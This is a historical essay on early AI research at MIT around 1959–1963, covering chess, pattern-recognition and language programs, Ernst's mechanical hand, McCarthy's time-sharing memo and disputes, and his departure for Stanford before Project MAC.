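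In 1964 Newell and Simon called the students' chess program "probably the best chess playing program to date". They added that it had sometimes done well against quite good players who gave it large odds, such as starting without a queen. A program that needs such odds is far from masterly, so both the praise and the students' forecast reflect how weak competing programs were.

McCarthy later used an improved version of Kotok's program in a correspondence match against a program from Moscow. The Computer History Museum's *John McCarthy, artificial intelligence pioneer, playing chess at Stanford's IBM 7090* gives the result as a 3-1 win for the Soviet program in 1967. By then Richard Greenblatt, an MIT programmer and good chess player, had studied Kotok's program and decided he could do better. He added about fifty heuristics from his own knowledge of the game, and his program played far better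 than Kotok's.

### Drawings, sentences and a mechanical hand

Louis Hodes used LISP to recognize shapes in line drawings. The input was a picture on a grid of 100 by 100 squares. The first part of his process found the vertices and measured the lines between them, and the second part worked only with the resulting description. The description listed each vertex with the lines that started there, so every line appeared twice, once from each end.

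For each line, Hodes recorded the length, the angles at both ends and two measures of curvature. The first measure was the difference between the two angles. This difference is zero for an S-shaped line that begins and ends at the same angle, so the second measure added up the bends in both directions. He counted a line as straight only if both measures were small. Other functions found lines that continued through a vertex and sets of three vertices that formed a triangle.

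Hodes also wrote a program to find triangles in overlapping figures. This is harder because the points where figures cross cut their sides into pieces, which the program has to rejoin. In January 1961 he described only the second part of the process in detail, so it is hard to tell from his account how well the whole process worked on real pictures.

Two undergraduates, S. Dunten and J. Martinson, were writing a LISP program to answer questions in English. It put each sentence into a fixed order of subject, verb, direct object and indirect object. They planned to put questions into the same order and find answers by comparing them with the sentences. "Who gave Mary the book?" would match "John gave Mary the book" except in the subject, so the answer would be "John." By January 1961 the program could handle simple sentences, and the part for compound sentences was nearly done, but they had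 not started on the part that would answer questions. A. V. Phillips had already written a master's thesis in mathematics on a question-answering program in 1960.

The project had wanted a mechanical hand from the beginning. In January 1959 Bobrow, Minsky and Shannon were designing one for a computer to operate, partly to find a way of representing physical actions in the machine. But Heinrich Ernst, who is on none of the project's lists above, was the one who built a working system. *Processing and Transmission of Information* (Arthurs, Elias et al., 1960) lists him in a different RLE group, which Shannon also belonged to. Shannon supervised Ernst's doctoral thesis in electrical engineering, *MH-1, a computer-operated mechanical hand* (Ernst, 1962).

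Computers usually relied on a person to observe the physical world and decide what to do there. Ernst programmed the TX-0, an experimental computer at MIT, to do part of this work. Once someone had given the hand a goal, the computer used what it sensed to choose a reasonable course of action. Ernst described this as simulating "awareness and understanding".

Ernst's thesis dates from December 1961, which agrees with Minsky's statement in January 1963 that the work had been finished a year before. Minsky counted the hand among his group's research areas and wanted to continue with it. He hoped that a computer guided by a visual sensor would eventually handle very small objects.

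### The proof checker and the theses of 1962

Abrahams's proof checker grew out of McCarthy's hope that computers would check proofs about programs. Textbook proofs leave out many steps because readers can fill them in and would be bored by them. A simple checking program needs every step, which makes the proof very tedious to write. In January 1960 McCarthy suggested that the writer could instead supply a procedure for generating the missing steps, since a computer can carry out a long calculation reliably.

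Abrahams began programming part of this scheme, and three years later he was completing his dissertation on it. His system took fairly informal statements about a proof and expanded them into detailed applications of the rules of logic. Minsky called it a mechanization of the phrase "the reader will easily verify", but did not report which proofs it had checked. Abrahams was working on mathematical proofs in general, not specifically proofs about programs.

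Several other students were in the middle of their theses when McCarthy left in 1962. T. G. Evans had almost finished a study of analogies between pictures, and in October he wrote a memo about a program for geometric analogy problems. In these problems, one figure is related to a second, and the task is to find the figure that is related to a third in the same way. Ivan Sutherland had completed Sketchpad, a system for describing pictures to a computer, which Minsky called "superb". Lawrence Roberts was studying how to describe three-dimensional objects.

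Daniel Bobrow and Bertram Raphael worked on language. Bobrow wanted a program that could solve word problems from high-school algebra, which required it to interpret ordinary sentences. Raphael studied how a program could interpret statements about a situation that it represented internally as a kind of picture. In April 1963 he wrote a memo on how a computer could represent meaning.

Minsky reported both projects under the same heading as the advice taker, although Bobrow and Raphael wanted their programs to accept ordinary language instead of formal logic. Bobrow could simplify his task by limiting it to algebra, where a program needs relatively little information about the world.

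Minsky did not name the supervisors of these theses in the 1963 report, but he stayed closely involved with three of the theses. According to the group's *Bibliography* (1971), the final versions of the work by Evans, Bobrow and Raphael appeared in *Semantic Information Processing*, which Minsky edited in 1968.

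## Time-sharing and McCarthy's departure for Stanford in 1962

By his own account, McCarthy left MIT largely because of a dispute about time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer interactively at the same time. He had wanted it for artificial intelligence since he arrived in 1957. In his notes of 1972, he recalled believing that the research required interaction, especially to run the advice taker. People were supposed to improve that program by telling it things, which would be hopeless if it answered only once a day.

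In 2007 McCarthy told the Computer History Museum that a researcher should sit at a terminal, see what the program does and improve it. But researchers spent most of that time thinking, and computers were too expensive to sit idle. Time-sharing let other people use the machine during the pauses.

### The memo to Morse

McCarthy proposed time-sharing to Morse, the Computation Center's director, in a memo of January 1, 1959, *A Time Sharing Operator Program for our Projected IBM 709* (McCarthy, 1959). MIT expected a new transistorized computer from IBM in about July 1960, and McCarthy wanted to start preparing immediately. He based his argument on debugging, which concerned every user, rather than on artificial intelligence.

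Most users of early computers wrote their own programs, although the designers had expected them to run standard programs repeatedly on new data. Once a program worked, a single run solved the problem, so most of the time went into finding mistakes. The Computation Center took between 3 and 36 hours to return the results of a run, and McCarthy wanted to reduce this to about a second for some purposes.

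McCarthy considered a typical program of 500 instructions and a three-minute debugging run. In that time the 704 could execute 7 million instructions, or 14,000 for each one in the program. Yet a programmer who stepped through the program would find most of the errors after executing each instruction no more than ten times. The machine spent most of its time converting programs and numbers from one form to another, and reading and writing tapes and cards.

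Programmers also printed far more than they read. To find a mistake, a programmer might need to look at only 20 of 1,000 memory locations, but couldn't pick out the 20 in advance because he used each one to decide where to look next. Printing them one per run would take at least 60 hours. At a keyboard, the programmer could check a location, correct the program and try again at once. McCarthy guessed that people would get their programs working five times as fast, which he thought was conservative. He expected a smaller saving in machine time.

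McCarthy asked for modest hardware. Users would need typewriters or display devices. The computer would need an interrupt, which lets an outside signal switch it from one program to another. It would also need an "exchange" to pass information between the machine and the users' devices. He considered the exchange the biggest engineering problem, though IBM might already have solved it.

The programming was harder because MIT would have "a continuously changing population of programs, most of which are erroneous", whereas the programs that shared a computer on earlier systems were finished and designed to run together. The system would have to find space in memory for each program, regain control when one stopped or got stuck in a loop, and prevent a bad program from damaging the others. McCarthy suggested an alarm clock to interrupt programs that ran too long. He also suggested hardware to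 confine each program to its own part of memory, but he wasn't sure that IBM could add it, so he listed some weaker software remedies.

McCarthy wrote in his 1983 reminiscences that his main technical error was underestimating the computing capacity time-sharing would need. He also admitted that he hadn't told Morse how many terminals he wanted or where they would go, and feared he had been trying to make the job look easier than it was.

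Someone later suggested that the date on the memo was a mistake for 1960. McCarthy doubted this, because by the end of 1959 he would have called the new machine by its name, the 7090. The MIT Computation Center's *On Operator Systems* (1959), a memo of February 16 on the same ideas, supports him because it already uses that name. In *The Compatible Time Sharing System (1961–1973)* (Walden and Van Vleck, 2011), Fernando Corbató, later the Center's deputy director, also remembers McCarthy presenting the proposal at one of Morse's staff meetings in 1959.

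On March 3, McCarthy asked some of the MIT Computation Center's experienced users what they thought. The Center's rough minutes show a mixed response. Two users, Douglas Ross and Michael Barnett, thought that being able to intervene in a running program was valuable in itself. But Barnett also warned that bad programmers might clog the typewriters, and Dean Arden, the Center's director of research, thought that an on-line user would waste a lot of computer time. Fox, who joined the project within a year, said that her group could survive on two runs a day.

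### LISP from a typewriter

Work began before the new computer arrived. IBM had developed an interrupt for the 704 so that Boeing could connect the machine to a wind tunnel. The interrupt rented for $2,500 a month, but MIT begged IBM for a free one and eventually got it. Arnold Siegel, an engineer, then connected a Flexowriter, an electric typewriter that could exchange characters with the computer.

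In the progress report of January 1960, McCarthy and Minsky wrote that Luckham and Edwards were finishing the programs that would let people run LISP from the Flexowriter while the machine also ran the Center's ordinary jobs. They added that experiments had indicated the group would debug its programs much faster on-line, but they gave no measurements to compare with the factor of five in the memo.

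McCarthy demonstrated on-line LISP to companies affiliated with MIT. The audience watched from a lecture room over closed-circuit television as he typed in the computer room. A small program at the bottom of memory collected his typing while someone else's job ran. When that job ended, the computer loaded a program to respond to what he had typed, ran it until it needed more input, and went back to the queue. This worked because at certain hours the Center limited every job to one minute. McCarthy called the method "time-stealing" and considered it only a prelude to time-sharing.

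### Teager takes over

Morse liked the memo, but he had someone else in mind to do the work. McCarthy recalled in a 1989 interview with the Charles Babbage Institute that Morse asked him whether he wanted to do time-sharing or artificial intelligence, and mentioned Herbert Teager, a new assistant professor of electrical engineering. McCarthy chose artificial intelligence and let Teager have time-sharing. In McCarthy's 1983 account, Morse only asked whether he would mind handing the project over, since artificial intelligence was his main interest. Either way, it was an odd choice to offer, because McCarthy wanted time-sharing in order to do artificial intelligence.

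McCarthy thought Teager had come to MIT around the time of the LISP demonstration. But Teager was at the users' meeting in March 1959, and Luckham and Edwards still had not finished the LISP programs ten months later. McCarthy either demonstrated an early version or misremembered the order of events.

Teager asked IBM for special registers to keep programs within their own memory, and IBM agreed. McCarthy had left them out of the February memo because, as he explained in a comment he added to it in 1984, he feared that a request for new hardware would make the proposal fail. He had expected the registers to slow the machine down, but they didn't.

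Teager never completed a time-sharing system. McCarthy called Teager's plans ambitious and vague, and *Early Days* (Corbató, 2014), a set of lecture slides, describes the effort as too ambitious and short of staff. In 1961 Corbató began a simpler system with two of the Center's programmers, Marjorie Merwin and Robert Daley. They used four Flexowriters that Teager had adapted, and stored each user's program on magnetic tape when it was not running. They demonstrated the system in November 1961, although McCarthy later dated the demonstration to 1962. The system became known as the Compatible Time-Sharing System, or CTSS.

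### The study of MIT's future computers

McCarthy soon returned to time-sharing anyway. Around 1960 MIT began to study its future computing needs. It set up a small committee of senior professors above a working committee that Teager chaired. McCarthy named the senior professors as Morse, Albert Hill and Fano, though in 1989 he was no longer sure about Fano. He added that Morse and Hill were not on speaking terms, so the senior committee may never have met.

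According to Corbató, the working committee had 15 members from key parts of MIT, who met many times without agreeing. After a couple of months, Teager called a meeting and presented a finished 137-page report, which concluded that MIT should get a Stretch, a very large IBM computer. The members revolted and re-formed the committee without him, with McCarthy as chairman. In April 1961 they produced their own 47-page report, recommending that MIT approach manufacturers about a large central computer for time-sharing.

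McCarthy's accounts agree with this. In 1989 he said that the "majority report" was only Teager and the "minority report" was everybody else. He said Teager had wanted the Stretch as an interim machine while MIT planned something more ambitious. By 1983 McCarthy had decided getting the Stretch would have been a good idea after all, because his own committee's plan had run into trouble.

### IBM, the survey and the steam shovels

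The committee wanted MIT to ask manufacturers for proposals and then ask the government for the money. The members wrote the request, but the administration did not send it out. McCarthy explained the delay somewhat differently each time:

- **1983:** The committee had estimated the costs cautiously, so they looked very high. IBM also asked MIT to wait, saying that it would offer to meet MIT's needs at little or no cost.
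- **1989:** IBM made this request to MIT's president, Julius Stratton, and then did nothing. McCarthy did not mention the cost estimates.
- **2007:** The high estimates had scared MIT into stalling, and he should have underestimated the cost instead. He mentioned a dispute between MIT and IBM, but not as a reason for the stall.

These explanations are compatible, since an administration facing a large bill would have been glad to wait for a free computer. IBM's offer did not come soon, because its new System/360 computers took longer to design than its managers expected. Meanwhile, relations between IBM and MIT deteriorated over the patent on magnetic core memory.

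Stratton then proposed a new study, including a survey of how much MIT's computer users wanted time-sharing. McCarthy refused to do it. In all three accounts, he compared it to asking ditchdiggers whether there was a need for steam shovels.

McCarthy was probably right that a survey of people who had never tried time-sharing would have been a poor guide, since even the developers of CTSS misjudged how it would be used. Tom Van Vleck, who later helped run CTSS, recalled in Walden and Van Vleck's volume that they had expected the main benefit to be interactive computing and debugging. Keeping files on the machine, where people could share them, turned out to matter much more. But Stratton was considering a very expensive computer, and some of the users McCarthy consulted in 1959 had reasonable doubts.

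MIT was still working on time-sharing. In the spring and summer of 1962, while the plan for the large computer was stalled, the Computation Center replaced its 709 with a 7090 and added a disk and a second bank of memory for CTSS. CTSS began regular service there in the summer of 1963, less than a year after McCarthy left, although he had thought there was no prospect of converting the Center's only computer to time-sharing.

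### Forsythe's offer

George Forsythe, who was building up computer science at Stanford, invited McCarthy to come back. In 1983 McCarthy said only that the invitation came at about the time of the proposed survey and that he was happy to return to California. In 1989 he did not mention the invitation, and said "So I left" right after his remark about steam shovels.

The 2007 account is different. Stanford had let McCarthy go in the 1950s, when it kept only two of its three acting assistant professors in mathematics. When Forsythe called, McCarthy tried to put him off by saying he would come back only as a full professor. Forsythe thought he could arrange that. McCarthy was very surprised, since MIT had just made him an associate professor.

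If this is right, McCarthy was not looking for another job, and the professorship probably mattered as much as the dispute. The 1989 interview is not strong evidence against this, because McCarthy (1990) warned in a letter to the Charles Babbage Institute that his answers in the transcript were sometimes too sketchy, and that readers might see a connection where he had merely changed the subject. He also wrote, on his web page *Of Historical Interest*, that there was no reason to think the 1983 account more or less accurate than his memories of LISP, which Stoyan had corrected from the documents.

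Corbató supports the general story, writing that McCarthy "felt MIT stalling" and went to Stanford in the fall of 1962. He also gave the length of both committee reports, so he may have checked the documents. But only McCarthy described Morse's question, IBM's request to wait, the proposed survey and the conversation with Forsythe.

In his 1983 essay, Minsky wrote that McCarthy had invented time-sharing "in frustration" with punched cards and machine operators, and that he left to start a new laboratory. He did not mention a dispute. Minsky told the Academy of Achievement simply that McCarthy "went west". He may have left the dispute out because he was not much involved in it, so his silence is weak evidence against McCarthy's version.

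### Two groups

At Stanford, McCarthy joined the computer science division of the mathematics department. The Digital Equipment Corporation gave him a small computer, the PDP-1, in its most basic configuration. He knew the model well from consulting one day a week at the research company Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), where he had supervised the programming of a time-sharing system for it. That system was ready at about the time he left MIT.

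McCarthy then asked J. C. R. Licklider for money to work on artificial intelligence. Licklider was a psychologist who had been at BBN and now directed computer research at ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. He was reluctant at first because the two men had been too close at BBN. McCarthy suggested sending the proposal to outside reviewers. Licklider did not do this, but he eventually gave McCarthy a small contract, starting in June 1963. McCarthy thought he had spent it on people, mainly students.

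The PDP-1 soon turned out to be too small, but the Stanford group used it to study Kalah, a game in which players move stones around a board of pits. They proved that the first player can always win if each pit starts with three stones. At MIT, Hart was working on the same game.

Minsky now ran the MIT group alone. In the January 1963 progress report, he listed eight areas of work: solving differential equations, handling conflicting goals in games, recognizing patterns, reasoning about statements in language, mathematical aids, the mechanical hand, neural nets and time-sharing. Under time-sharing, he described an ambitious plan for a laboratory where visiting mathematicians and physicists could work with a heuristic program on equations too cumbersome to handle on paper. The laboratory still needed a control language and suitable display consoles.

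Minsky planned to keep working closely with McCarthy, who would continue to maintain and develop LISP from Stanford. He also wrote that the field was limited only by the machines and the amount of "qualified effort" people could put into it. This was optimistic, given how little the group had to show for four years of work on the advice taker. In 2007 McCarthy said that human-level artificial intelligence required new ideas, and nobody could know when someone would have them.

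The group still had enough money after McCarthy left. In January 1963 it had grants from the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health, and support from the Computation Center. McCarthy and Minsky had acknowledged the same three sources a year earlier, so the group had broadened its funding before McCarthy left.

In the fall of 1962, just as McCarthy left, Licklider came to MIT with about $10 million to offer for time-sharing. McCarthy later heard that Licklider had wanted him to lead the project and had practically forced it on MIT, but he acknowledged that Fano described the arrangement as more mutual. According to Corbató, the first meeting was a disaster, full of bickering, after which Fano volunteered to lead and wrote a proposal in a week. This became Project MAC, which began in 1963 and included Minsky's group. Minsky called it a "golden age of financial support".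 He ran the group with Seymour Papert, a mathematician who had studied child development with Jean Piaget. In *1968–1969 Progress Report*, Minsky and Papert (1969) still called the group Project MAC's A.I. Group, in a summary that includes some work up to February 1970. By December 1970 the group had separated from Project MAC, and in *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, Minsky and Papert (1970) applied for money as the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory.
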